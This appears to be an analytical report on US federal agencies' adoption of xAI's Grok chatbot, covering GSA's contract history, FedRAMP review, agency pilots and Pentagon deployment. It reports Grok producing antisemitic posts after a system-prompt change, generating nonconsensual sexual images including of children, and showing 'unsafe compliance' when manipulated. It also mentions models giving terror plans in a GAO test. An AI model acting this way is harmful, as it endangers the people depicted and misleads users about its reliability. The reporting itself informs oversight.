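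Livermore marked the testing and the impact assessment for its Grok pilot as still in progress. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the checks are required for high-impact AI, and a tool for general questions would not normally count as that. Agencies have often not finished the checks even where they are required. Among the 445 high-impact systems in the 2025 inventory, AI Analytics found 45 with testing in place, 82 with testing in progress and 318 for which the agency had stated nothing. Livermore therefore disclosed more about testing for a minor pilot than agencies did for most of their high-impact systems.

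The records that Reuters reviewed in May 2026 still listed the project as a pilot, almost eleven months after it began, though the lab may not have updated the entry. Axios named Livermore among the places that depended on Claude, so Trump's order against Anthropic gave the lab a reason to look at Grok again. If the lab turned to Grok, the 2026 inventory should list it as deployed.

### The Election Assistance Commission

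The EAC is by far the smallest of the four, and its reasons for trying Grok are the least clear, since Reuters doesn't describe the task. Livermore and the EAC together account for three references to Grok, so one of them must have listed it at least twice. FedScoop mentions a single pilot at Livermore, which makes the EAC slightly more likely to have the extra listing. Even then, the EAC would have run only two small trials.

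The Election Assistance Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, published in September 2025, set out how the agency would handle any new AI tool. Staff who want one have to explain its purpose, inputs, outputs and safeguards. The proposal then goes for review to a board that includes the executive director, the general counsel and the heads of technology and finance. The agency also keeps a list of approved systems.

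Under the plan, the EAC logs every proposed use in its inventory, while OPM waits until a use reaches the pilot phase. An agency that records AI this early tends to list small experiments that a larger department would not have recorded. The EAC may be among only four agencies listing Grok as much because of its record keeping as because of any special interest in Grok.

The plan does not name Grok or any competing chatbot, so it is unclear what the commission was comparing Grok with. It does indicate why the trial might have been slow. The EAC had no dedicated AI staff apart from its chief AI officer, and it was changing its policies to require FedRAMP-authorized environments. That requirement could have been an obstacle for Grok, depending on which version the commission was testing and what level of security it wanted.

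Under its plan, the EAC, which helps run elections, gives extra scrutiny to any AI it uses to deal with the public or make decisions about its programs. The commission has not said whether it intended to use Grok for internal work, such as summarizing reports, or for something riskier, such as answering questions from county election offices.

When Reuters asked in May 2026, the commission was still evaluating Grok and had neither adopted nor rejected it.

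## The General Services Administration: Grok removed, restored and sold for 42 cents

In June 2025, the month Livermore began its pilot, GSA was already preparing to sell Grok to the rest of the government. It then dropped Grok and brought it back before announcing a deal in late September. Contract files, web listings and an email document parts of this sequence, but public accounts of the motives come mostly from GSA employees who spoke to reporters anonymously.

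### The June meeting and the July posts

GSA employees met xAI representatives on June 4, without Musk, according to an unnamed source in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Some staff had doubts. One employee told Wired, according to The Independent, that they kept asking "Are you sure?" and were told "we gotta have Grok".

The earliest document dates from three weeks later. FedScoop found an xAI service agreement, in a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", on the website of Carahsoft, a company that resells technology to the government. The agreement refers to GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies can order, so agencies could apparently buy Grok by the end of June. Livermore's pilot began within days of the approval, so the lab may have bought Grok this way, though nobody has confirmed it.

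Grok also answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, and in early July it began posting antisemitic messages there. It called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler, claimed that Jews run Hollywood and made conspiratorial remarks about people with Jewish last names. Someone had apparently told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims by adding a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. xAI apologized and blamed an update to a code path, and the instruction later disappeared.

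At first the posts did not slow xAI's government business. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that on July 14 the company announced a government version of Grok, a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and its place on GSA's schedule. A GSA employee told Wired that leaders were asking "Where are we on Grok?" the week after the posts. The staff's reaction was "Do you not read a newspaper?"

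### Removed in August and back by the end of the month

On August 5, GSA (2025) announced that it had added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule, but did not mention Grok. In mid-August, FedScoop noticed that Carahsoft's page offered xAI's products only to state and local governments, while an archived copy had included federal buyers. A public code repository that mentioned GSA's work with Grok had disappeared in July, after FedScoop asked the agency about it.

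The removal is well documented, but the official reason for it is unclear, according to Futurism. Wired reported that staff were told to remove Grok shortly before GSA was due to announce a partnership with xAI. Two employees believed that the antisemitic posts were the cause. Their explanation is plausible, although the removal came about a month after the posts. Musk had also fallen out publicly with Trump in early June, but that explains the timing even less well, because GSA approved xAI's agreement three weeks later. Perhaps GSA's leaders were willing to keep Grok in a catalog that few people read, but not to publicly launch a chatbot that had just praised Hitler.

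GSA told FedScoop in August that it was "engaging all companies equally" and applying the same checks to each. It said the pace of approvals depended on how ready a company was and on GSA's own standards, and that a model's absence was not "exclusion or a final determination".

Later that month, Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, emailed his staff: "Team: Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". In the email, which Wired obtained, he wanted someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Landymore's *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI* reports that by that Friday, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both for sale on GSA Advantage, the government's online store.

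The words "go back" confirm what the anonymous employees had said about Grok's removal, but not the reason for it. In the email, a senior official also tells his staff that the White House wanted Grok restored. The email does not identify anyone at the White House, and it is about offering Grok for sale. Landymore's headline substantially overstates this by saying the White House ordered government workers to deploy Grok. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* is closer to the email's text.

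The email is hard to reconcile with equal treatment of all vendors, because there is no sign that the three competitors GSA listed on August 5 needed the White House to ask on their behalf. GSA could answer that restoring Grok only gave it the same status as those competitors.

### What GSA tested

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained in August how the agency approved AI models. Its AI safety team put each "family" of models through tests, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The results then went to a safety board. Whitman spoke of the evaluation of Grok 3 and Grok 4 as unfinished.

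A GSA official later told FedScoop that the team and data scientists from the Office of the Chief Data Officer had tried to reproduce the problems people had reported, tested both models for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. The Chief Data Officer's office then decided that Grok 4 could be used within the team's guidelines. FedScoop does not report any scores or say whether the team reproduced the antisemitic answers.

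The order of events is not entirely clear from this account. Whitman was still waiting for results in August, Grok was back on sale by the end of that month, and the official described the outcome only when GSA announced its deal on September 25. GSA may have put Grok back on the schedule before it finished testing. The deal also included Grok 4 Fast, a newer and cheaper model that the official did not mention. Since GSA approves whole families of models, it may have applied Grok 4's result to both.

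A less favorable assessment came out in February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* reported that a GSA team studying AI had circulated a report on Grok's safety problems to the agency's top officials. The team wrote that the failures went beyond rare cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok was too ready to do whatever a user asked when it ran without extra safeguards. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* said officials had warned that the model was overly compliant and easy to manipulate. The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to Futurism.

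Gruenbaum replied that GSA had reviewed xAI's models rigorously, had "followed established procedures" and was determined to keep Grok on the schedule.

Both assessments could be right. An agency with good engineers can add its own filters and instructions to Grok and stay within the guidelines, even if the model is unsafe without them. An agency as small as the EAC would depend much more on the safeguards xAI supplied.

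### Missing from USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a platform where federal employees could try out models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Grok was not among them when GSA announced the xAI deal in September, and it was still missing the following February. By then, officials had been told to add xAI's logo, so the website displayed the logo without offering the model. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Grok was missing largely because of safety concerns.

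For at least five months, an agency could order Grok from GSA for 42 cents but could not try it on USAi, the platform GSA had built for trying models. xAI probably lost some customers as a result, because an office that used USAi to choose a chatbot would not have found Grok there.

It is unclear whether GSA has added Grok since. Its November 2026 price list lists Grok separately. USAi is no longer free, and agencies pay a platform fee plus usage costs.

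### The deal and its competitors

Under the agreement GSA announced on September 25, 2025, an agency pays 42 cents for access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. The 18-month offer runs until March 2027. xAI also promised introductory training and a team of engineers to help agencies use the models. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk picked the number as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life.

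According to GSA's *OneGov IT* catalog, the price applies to each participating department, agency or bureau and covers all its employees, and the offer expires on March 14, 2027. The catalog lists Grok 4 Mini where the announcement had Grok 4 Fast, which may be a mistake.

If all 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory had accepted the offer at 42 cents each, xAI would have received $23.52, so the company was presumably hoping to make money later.

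GSA had made similar deals with five other companies in the seven weeks before:

| Company and product | Announced | Initial price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | August 6, 2025 | $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic, Claude | August 12, 2025 | $1 per agency | Up to one year |
| Google, Gemini for Government | August 2025 | 47 cents per agency | Through 2026 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Early September 2025 | Free for the first year | Varies by product |
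| Meta, Llama | September 22, 2025 | Free | No term reported |
| xAI, Grok | September 25, 2025 | 42 cents per agency | 18 months |

GSA promoted the xAI offer as its lowest price and longest term for AI so far. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) repeated the claim and noted that Grok undercut OpenAI, Musk's main rival. But Meta's models had become free three days earlier, and Microsoft was giving away a year of Copilot, so Grok was the cheapest only among paid products. Its term was also only slightly longer than the roughly 16 months of Google's offer, which was valid through 2026 according to Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, although each agency got only 12 months of Gemini at that price.

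ChatGPT's price is unclear. GSA (2025) advertised it at $1 per agency, but GSA's catalog later listed it at $1 per user. At the per-user price, an agency with 10,000 employees would owe $10,000 instead of $1. That is still very little for a year of a commercial chatbot, and too little to make an agency choose Grok over ChatGPT.

The more important difference is what agencies got for the money. For $1, they got a version of Claude that they could use for sensitive unclassified work because it supported FedRAMP High, according to GSA (2025). xAI's 42-cent deal included what GSA called an "upgrade path" to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits, and alignment with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels, which set how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. An agency that needed a more secure Grok would have to pay for one of those subscriptions. This probably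 mattered far more than the 58-cent difference in price to a department like HHS, whose two approved chatbots both ran in FedRAMP High environments.

### From pennies to paid contracts

Companies sell chatbots for pennies in the hope that agencies will come to depend on them. In an announcement by GSA in September 2026, Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before they committed to a long purchase. Now that they were using AI in regular operations, she said, paying for what they used was "the next logical step".

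OpenAI took that step first. Its $1 deal ended on September 30, 2026, and agencies now pay half the usual price for each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies measure use. The new terms last until the end of 2028. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that OpenAI also waived a monthly license fee of $15 per user, and that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount on tokens, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The announcement came eight months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

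An agency whose employees have used ChatGPT to write memos for a year will find it hard to take the tool away when the discount ends. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* called this "behavioral dependency". GSA had seen the risk early and said it kept the deals short so that no single model would dominate, according to Fortune. In September 2025 its officials also spoke of preventing vendors from creeping into agencies' infrastructure, MeriTalk reported. By that logic, xAI's longer deal gave it more time to win regular users before its discount ended.

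xAI has to win those users first, though, and an offer on GSA's website is several steps away from an employee typing a question into Grok:

1. The agency has to place an order. OneGov deals are not exempt from the normal purchasing rules, so officials may still need to get quotes and document why they chose a product.
2. Its security staff have to authorize the software for the agency's systems. GSA's *Buy SI* page tells agencies that every cloud provider must have FedRAMP authorization or be in the process of getting it.
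3. GSA recommends a trial with a small group before any large purchase.
4. Employees need a reason to open Grok when many of them already have Copilot or ChatGPT on their screens.

Agencies had 45 days outside the shutdown to complete these steps before they filed their 2025 inventories. Cutting the price to 42 cents makes only the first step easier, and the paperwork for that step still costs an agency far more than the product.

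GSA's figures for the program mostly measure access. The agency says its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion and expanded access for about 3.5 million federal employees, which is about $400 in savings per employee. It presumably calculated the savings by comparing the nominal prices with list prices. If so, the total includes licenses that agencies would never have bought at full price and that some employees never use.

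In August 2026, before the big deals expired, a GSA official named Smeltzer told FedScoop that the agency reviews which offers are useful to the government and which "may not have taken flight". Smeltzer did not name Grok, but that description fits it.

### The coalition against Grok

A coalition of more than 30 organizations, led by Public Citizen, has asked OMB three times to keep Grok out of the government. Its first letter was dated August 28, 2025, around the time Grok returned to GSA's schedule. Public Citizen (2025) listed Grok's failures, including the "MechaHitler" posts, an episode in May 2025 when it kept bringing up "white genocide", and sexual images of people who had not consented to them.

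The coalition's main legal argument relied on Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning that they should be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The coalition argued that a model that had praised Hitler after a change to its instructions could not meet that standard.

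In a second letter on October 29, the coalition objected to the new 42-cent contract. It also cited testimony by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who by the coalition's reading had acknowledged that Grok's reported behavior contradicted the order (Public Citizen, 2025). In the letter's web version, Public Citizen quotes Musk calling Grok "too compliant to user prompts". GSA's team reached much the same conclusion a few months later.

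The third letter, from February 2, 2026, followed the worst of the controversies. Around the turn of the year, Grok was producing sexualized pictures of real people, including children, at the request of users on X. On December 28 alone, it reportedly made about one nonconsensual sexual image a minute, or 1,440 that day, according to Public Citizen (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren later cited a much larger estimate of more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them showing children, in a letter asking Defense Secretary Hegseth about the Pentagon's use of Grok (Warren, 2026). The New York Times had reported that the millions appeared within days, so either the pace rose enormously in January or the two estimates count different things. Musk announced in January that xAI would limit the image tools to paying customers. State attorneys general and several US allies opened investigations.

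The coalition has a good point about xAI. Twice in about six months, the company let its main product do something that almost any competent test would have caught, and an agency that buys Grok relies on xAI to test the next version. Still, both scandals happened on X, where Grok may run with different instructions and filters from the government version, and an employee who uses Grok to summarize a report is unlikely to run into either problem.

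The argument that Grok fails the executive order's requirement is weaker than it looks. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, considers the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". If nobody can say how a model would pass, it is difficult to show that Grok fails and its competitors don't. Nor is Grok the only model that gives harmful answers in general. *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (Alder, 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office found in November 2026 that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave them too.

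The administration has responded mainly through GSA, which says it tested Grok, found Grok 4 acceptable, keeps monitoring it and treats all vendors alike. GSA did not withdraw the offer after any of the three letters or after its own team's report.

### The 2026 contract clause and the offer today

GSA has since written parts of the bias requirement into its contracts. In late September 2026 it issued a clause on AI purchases that agencies could use immediately in new contracts and had to use from October 19. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) explains that the final version drops most of the detail an earlier draft gave on the "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy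 and objectivity, and the government keeps the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content".

The clause applies to new contracts, so it probably does not affect xAI's 2025 deal but would apply to a successor. When the current offer ends in March 2027, xAI may have to show the government how it tests Grok for bias, which is roughly what the coalition had been asking for.

The xAI offer has hardly changed. On November 25, 2026, Grok was still on GSA's price list at 42 cents per agency until March 2027. The offer was only for federal agencies, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounts now extend to state and local governments. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google's 47-cent price will last until February 28. The search company Perplexity charges 25 cents.

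An agency with a tight budget could now avoid usage-based bills for a few months by switching to Grok, an advantage Grok lacked in 2025. ChatGPT and Claude charge agencies by use, and a few heavy users can run up much of the cost, as an analyst at the research firm Forrester warned in a blog post that Wilkinson quotes. If few agencies switch even now, something other than price has kept them away from Grok.

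## Homeland Security, Agriculture and Veterans Affairs: approval and a lost bid

The most obvious possible explanation is the lack of security approval. Agency officials usually want a FedRAMP review before they let employees use a cloud service. xAI had not completed one for Grok in 2025 and still hasn't.

### Homeland Security: promotion without approval

DOGE began promoting Grok before GSA had a deal to offer. In May 2025, Reuters' *Musk’s DOGE expanding his Grok AI in U.S. government, raising conflict concerns* (2025) cited three people who said that DOGE was increasingly using the chatbot to analyze government data. One, who knew about DOGE's activities, said its staff used a customized version of Grok to answer questions, prepare reports and analyze data. The other two said that over the previous two months DOGE staff had told officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS)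 to use Grok, which the department had not approved. "They were pushing it to be used across the department," one said.

A 2024 DHS policy let staff use ChatGPT, Claude and a tool from Grammarly, but only with non-sensitive data. For more sensitive material, the department had built its own chatbot. In May 2025, officials abruptly cut off all the commercial tools because they suspected workers of putting sensitive data into them, according to two of Reuters' sources. The department's own chatbot stayed available. DOGE had been promoting Grok at the department shortly before the cutoff.

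A DHS spokesperson denied the story, saying, "DOGE hasn't pushed any employees to use any particular tools or products," and did not respond to further questions. Reuters left out this denial when it recalled the episode in its 2026 article on Grok. But two people gave Reuters the same account, and a blanket denial without details does little to rebut it.

Reuters could not find out whether anyone at DHS did what DOGE asked. In its later count, Reuters listed no Grok use at the department. Staff may have ignored DOGE, the May shutdown may have stopped them from using Grok, or some may have used it without anyone recording it.

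A criminal statute bars officials from taking part in government matters that could benefit them financially. It also covers temporary "special government employees", as Musk was. Richard Painter, a former ethics counsel to President George W. Bush, told Reuters that Musk could have violated the statute if he was directly involved in decisions to use Grok. If DOGE staff were promoting it without him, perhaps to win his favor, Painter thought this would look like self-dealing but would not break that law. Reuters did not report any direct involvement by Musk, and prosecutors rarely use the statute.

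Reuters could not establish whether the government would have paid for Grok at DHS, or how much. GSA's deal four months later made the direct payment trivial, but the data could have been worth far more than the payment. Experts warned that Musk might see nonpublic information about contracts at agencies that do business with his companies, or that xAI might train Grok on government data. Nobody showed that either had happened, and Reuters could not determine what data DOGE had given the chatbot.

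Some members of Congress had raised similar concerns earlier in their *Congressional letter to administration on DOGE use of AI*. It cited reports that a DOGE staffer who also worked for SpaceX had used xAI's Grok-2 model to build an "AI assistant" for colleagues and hosted it on the staffer's own website. This assistant may be the customized Grok that Reuters' source described, though Reuters did not make the connection.

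### How FedRAMP works

DHS's list of permitted chatbots was an internal policy. FedRAMP works across the government, and its purpose is to spare each agency from investigating the same cloud service from scratch. GSA (2025), which runs the program, describes it as standardized and reusable. On the traditional route, the process goes roughly like this:

1. An agency agrees to sponsor the service. In Carahsoft's *FedRAMP Gov Buyers Guide 2025* (2025), the reseller describes this as a partnership between the agency and the cloud company.
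2. The company documents how it meets the required controls, which are specific safeguards, such as rules on who can log in or what happens after an intrusion. The High level has more than 400 of them, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.
3. An outside assessor tests whether the controls work.
4. The sponsoring agency reviews the results. If it accepts the remaining risk, it signs an authorization to operate the service.
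5. FedRAMP reviews the whole package and lists the service as certified.
6. Other agencies can reuse the package. Each still signs its own authorization, but it doesn't need to repeat the testing.

The last step makes the effort worthwhile for a company. By May 2026, agencies had signed 36 authorizations for CrowdStrike's Falcon, the security product that OSHRC listed, according to FedRAMP's marketplace, a public list of cloud services.

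Since 2025, FedRAMP has offered a faster route called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and does not require an agency sponsor. In May 2026, FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" for its own approvals and began sorting services into classes, where B corresponds to the old Low level, C to Moderate and D to High.

Certification does not prove that a product is secure. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, points out that outside assessors are paid by the companies they assess. She also describes FedRAMP, the program that reviews Grok, as an early target of DOGE, the group that promoted Grok. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a very large Microsoft cloud product even though the company had not fully explained how it protects sensitive data. Vineet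 Jain therefore goes too far in suggesting that Grok lacks the security that federal work demands. An unfinished review does not show how secure Grok is, and competitors with finished reviews may have weaknesses too.

FedRAMP also does not address the most notorious problem with Grok, its output. The controls cover matters such as access, monitoring and incident response, and a chatbot could pass all of them and still praise Hitler. OpenAI's products show the same gap. According to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026), agencies got GPT-5.6 through the already approved ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of the new models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

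### Agriculture sponsors Grok

The Department of Agriculture's sponsorship became public on April 13, 2026. In Fast Company's *Agriculture Department plans to use Grok, despite growing concerns over the chatbot* (2026), the department said it planned to use Grok for a range of applications. FedScoop confirmed the sponsorship through a source the same day.

The department is a plausible sponsor, since FedRAMP's *Department of Agriculture* page lists 15 authorizations for it. FedScoop called the department the "latest known user" of Grok because of the sponsorship, but an agency can sponsor a product without using it. The three technology employees who spoke to Reuters about five weeks later knew of no one there using Grok. They could easily have missed a small trial in such a large department, but a wide rollout would be much harder to miss because IT staff normally install new software and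 answer questions about it. Most likely the department had a plan in April and little or no use by late May.

USDA's list for the 2025 inventory, which the department now calls its *Super Intelligence Inventory*, was last updated in January 2026, three months before the sponsorship became public. Agriculture's absence from Reuters' count is therefore not evidence that the plan failed.

The FedRAMP marketplace has an entry that is very probably xAI's. It lists a High review on the traditional route, with an agency authorization in process as of April 10, 2026, the Friday before the news broke. By May, xAI's "Grok for Government" was on the marketplace, on the same route and also without any authorizations. The match in date, level and route makes a mistake unlikely but does not confirm that the entry is xAI's. If it is, the review was still in process in late November, and no agency had signed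 an authorization.

FedScoop cites an estimate by the accounting firm Schellman that the whole process could take a couple of years, so seven months without a result is not a bad sign. On that schedule, Grok would get its High certification around the spring of 2028, about a year after the 42-cent offer ends.

xAI probably chose the slow route because it wanted the High level. The faster 20x process had not produced a single High certification by November 2026, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, and FedRAMP was still working out the requirements for a pilot at that level. A Moderate certification through 20x might have come much sooner and would have been enough for memos and social media posts. xAI may have judged that the larger contracts, with departments that hold sensitive records, were worth the wait.

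Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that approving Grok would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI, mainly because of its biased answers. The concern is reasonable, but FedRAMP is poorly suited to address it, because reviewers who check passwords and network logs aren't qualified to judge a chatbot's politics. GSA's contract clause on ideological content at least addresses such bias.

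### When competitors got approval

Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced on June 11, more than three months before GSA's deal with xAI, that agencies could use Claude for FedRAMP High work. They could do so through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, in the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government. Anthropic now lists two more ways to use Claude in a High environment, through Google's cloud and through its own product, Claude for Government.

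An agency can use the same model through several products, and the cloud company that hosts the model often holds the approval. The FedRAMP marketplace lists Anthropic's own application as "not yet certified", with no authorizations, so that listing alone would make the company look no further along than xAI.

OpenAI took the 20x route. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, according to FedRAMP (2025), a company had to offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, be on GSA's schedule and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product to qualify, in early September.

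The marketplace dates ChatGPT Enterprise's certification to January 9, 2026, and FedRAMP now lists it at Moderate. The January approval was probably at the Low level, since OpenAI (2026) did not announce Moderate until April 27. OpenAI had originally hoped to reach Low by early November.

These dates weaken the idea that agencies avoided Grok because it lacked FedRAMP approval. ChatGPT Enterprise also lacked approval when agencies filed their 2025 inventories on December 22, yet HHS and OPM had both begun giving ChatGPT to all their staff in September.

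By March 2026, HHS's ChatGPT ran in a High environment, a level OpenAI's own service has not reached, so the department was presumably using OpenAI's models inside another company's approved cloud, most likely Microsoft's. xAI does not seem to have had a similar arrangement in 2025, when GSA's 42-cent deal offered FedRAMP alignment only as part of a paid upgrade.

Google also had approved infrastructure. Google's *FedRAMP overview* lists Gemini for Government at High, under the Google Cloud package, and at Low through FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* entry dates the Low certification to January 21, 2026. An official who saw only that entry could underestimate what agencies may do with Gemini.

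Microsoft's start date is the hardest to establish, because Copilot came to many agencies as an addition to office software they already had. The version of Microsoft 365 for more sensitive government work had three authorizations on the marketplace by May 2026, but that does not show when Copilot became part of it.

| Product | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, through Amazon | High | June 2025 |
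| Gemini for Government | High, through Google Cloud | Unclear |
| Gemini for Government | Low, through 20x | January 21, 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Moderate, through 20x | Announced April 27, 2026, after a first certification in January |
| Microsoft Copilot | Unclear | Unclear |
| Perplexity | Moderate, through 20x | Around the start of November 2026 |
| Grok for Government | High, under review | In process since April 2026 |

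Will reports that Perplexity's certification covers use by GSA and the Department of Agriculture. Agriculture, which is sponsoring Grok, therefore has Perplexity as an approved AI search product while Grok's review continues.

The number of authorizations on the marketplace is a poor guide to how much agencies use a product. ChatGPT Enterprise has only one authorization, even though many government employees have ChatGPT. FedRAMP has said that agencies already widely use products from its 20x pilot, but that it lacks the data to show this. Grok has none because no agency has completed this process for it, but some agencies were using it anyway.

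### The lost bid at Veterans Affairs

In April 2026, the month Agriculture's sponsorship became public, xAI lost a bid to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to one unnamed person. The person told Reuters that the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. Reuters does not identify the winner or describe the product.

"Requirements" could mean many things. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and holds medical records, so it might well have insisted on High certification, which xAI could not have had by April. The department might also have tested the chatbot and found its answers too unreliable, or wanted it to work with existing software in ways xAI couldn't offer.

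Reuters describes the source only as familiar with the matter. That could mean an official who had scored the bids and would know why xAI lost, or an employee of a competing bidder who might have heard only a rumor.

Companies often lose bids, so even if the account is accurate, the loss is weak evidence about Grok without details of how many others bid or how close xAI came. xAI's decision to bid is more interesting than the loss. A product built for Veterans Affairs has to meet the needs of a particular office, so a win would have been good evidence of demand.

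### How much missing approval explains

Missing approval probably explains why Grok stayed small better than it explains why so few agencies tried it.

Approval matters a great deal for a chatbot that everyone in a department can use, because somebody will eventually paste in a medical record or a personnel file, as DHS apparently discovered. Both chatbots that HHS kept when it lost Claude ran in High environments. GSA requires, at minimum, that a company be in the process of getting FedRAMP authorization. xAI does not appear to have met that condition until April 2026, almost nine months after it announced a government version of Grok.

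Grok's lack of a FedRAMP certification did not rule out small trials. HHS, OPM, Livermore and the Election Assistance Commission all listed Grok without one, and Treasury tested it. Under the traditional process, an agency's own officials decide whether to accept the risk of a service, and that risk is low when a few people use a chatbot to draft posts that the public will read anyway. If another 20 or 30 agencies had wanted to run trials like these, the missing certification would probably not have stopped most of them.

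Some agencies may also have had little need for another general chatbot. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the government technologists she speaks to use chatbots tailored to their departments, such as the State Department's StateChat, and that these "aren't built on Grok". A department that has spent a year building its own tool on a competitor's model won't switch just because Grok passes a security review.

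Low demand can also delay approval. On the traditional route, a company needs an agency willing to sponsor its product. To qualify for the priority track, a product needed demand from five large agencies or the backing of their technology chiefs. By April 2026, FedScoop could name five large agencies with some connection to Grok, but they included Agriculture, whose technology staff had not seen anyone use it, and the Energy Department, where one laboratory was running a pilot. ChatGPT met the demand test in September 2025, before xAI signed its deal with GSA.

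## The Pentagon: Grok on military networks

The Pentagon has gone further with Grok than any civilian agency is known to have. In August 2026 it opened the chatbot to a workforce of about three million people and let them use it with sensitive unclassified data, while the civilian security review was still unfinished. The inventory exempts the department, so Reuters' count would not include any of this use.

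Reuters' finding could therefore be true of civilian agencies but not of the government as a whole. There is much less evidence about the military, though, and it consists mostly of contracts, announcements and one anonymous source.

### Four contracts with the same ceiling

The Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that each was worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps instead of just answering a question. The department did not name the missions, but it had previously said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection, among other things. xAI received its contract even though Trump had threatened that summer to cancel the government contracts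 of Musk's companies.

xAI's contract has a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon can spend under it, and the department may spend far less. Public accounts give only the ceiling, and how much the Pentagon has actually paid xAI is unknown. Reuters' phrase "a $200 million deal" makes it sound as though xAI had already earned the money. All four companies got the same ceiling, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon favored Grok.

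A contract's ceiling guarantees little, as Anthropic's shows. The contract was supposed to run for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Less than eight months after the announcement, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products.

### Grok arrives on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI site, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. In January, while governments were investigating the sexualized images Grok had made on X, Hegseth announced that the chatbot was coming. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) quotes him promising military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications" and adding that it "will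 not be woke". Musk had marketed Grok in much the same terms.

News reports differ on when Pentagon staff could start using Grok. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini, which implied that Grok was already available. But DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reports that Grok and ChatGPT both became available on August 31, 2026, and calls their arrival "long-anticipated". The Pentagon's news story, which the Air Force's Personnel Center republished as *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, also describes a site that opened with only Gemini and "now" has all three. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, though Congress has not changed its name.) The August date is more convincing.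 Breaking Defense probably took Hegseth's January announcement to mean that Grok was ready.

If so, the product became available almost eight months after the announcement, and Reuters published its article in the middle of that period. Reuters wrote only that Hegseth had announced Grok's addition, which is accurate. But a reader could easily conclude that three million people had access to Grok in May and were ignoring it, when most of them probably couldn't have opened it.

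The date also means that GenAI.mil's user figures are evidence of high demand for chatbots in the military, but not evidence about Grok. The site had 1.1 million users in February, according to Breaking Defense. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* gives the 1.5 million figure for June, and Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million when Grok and ChatGPT arrived. These people had been using Gemini.

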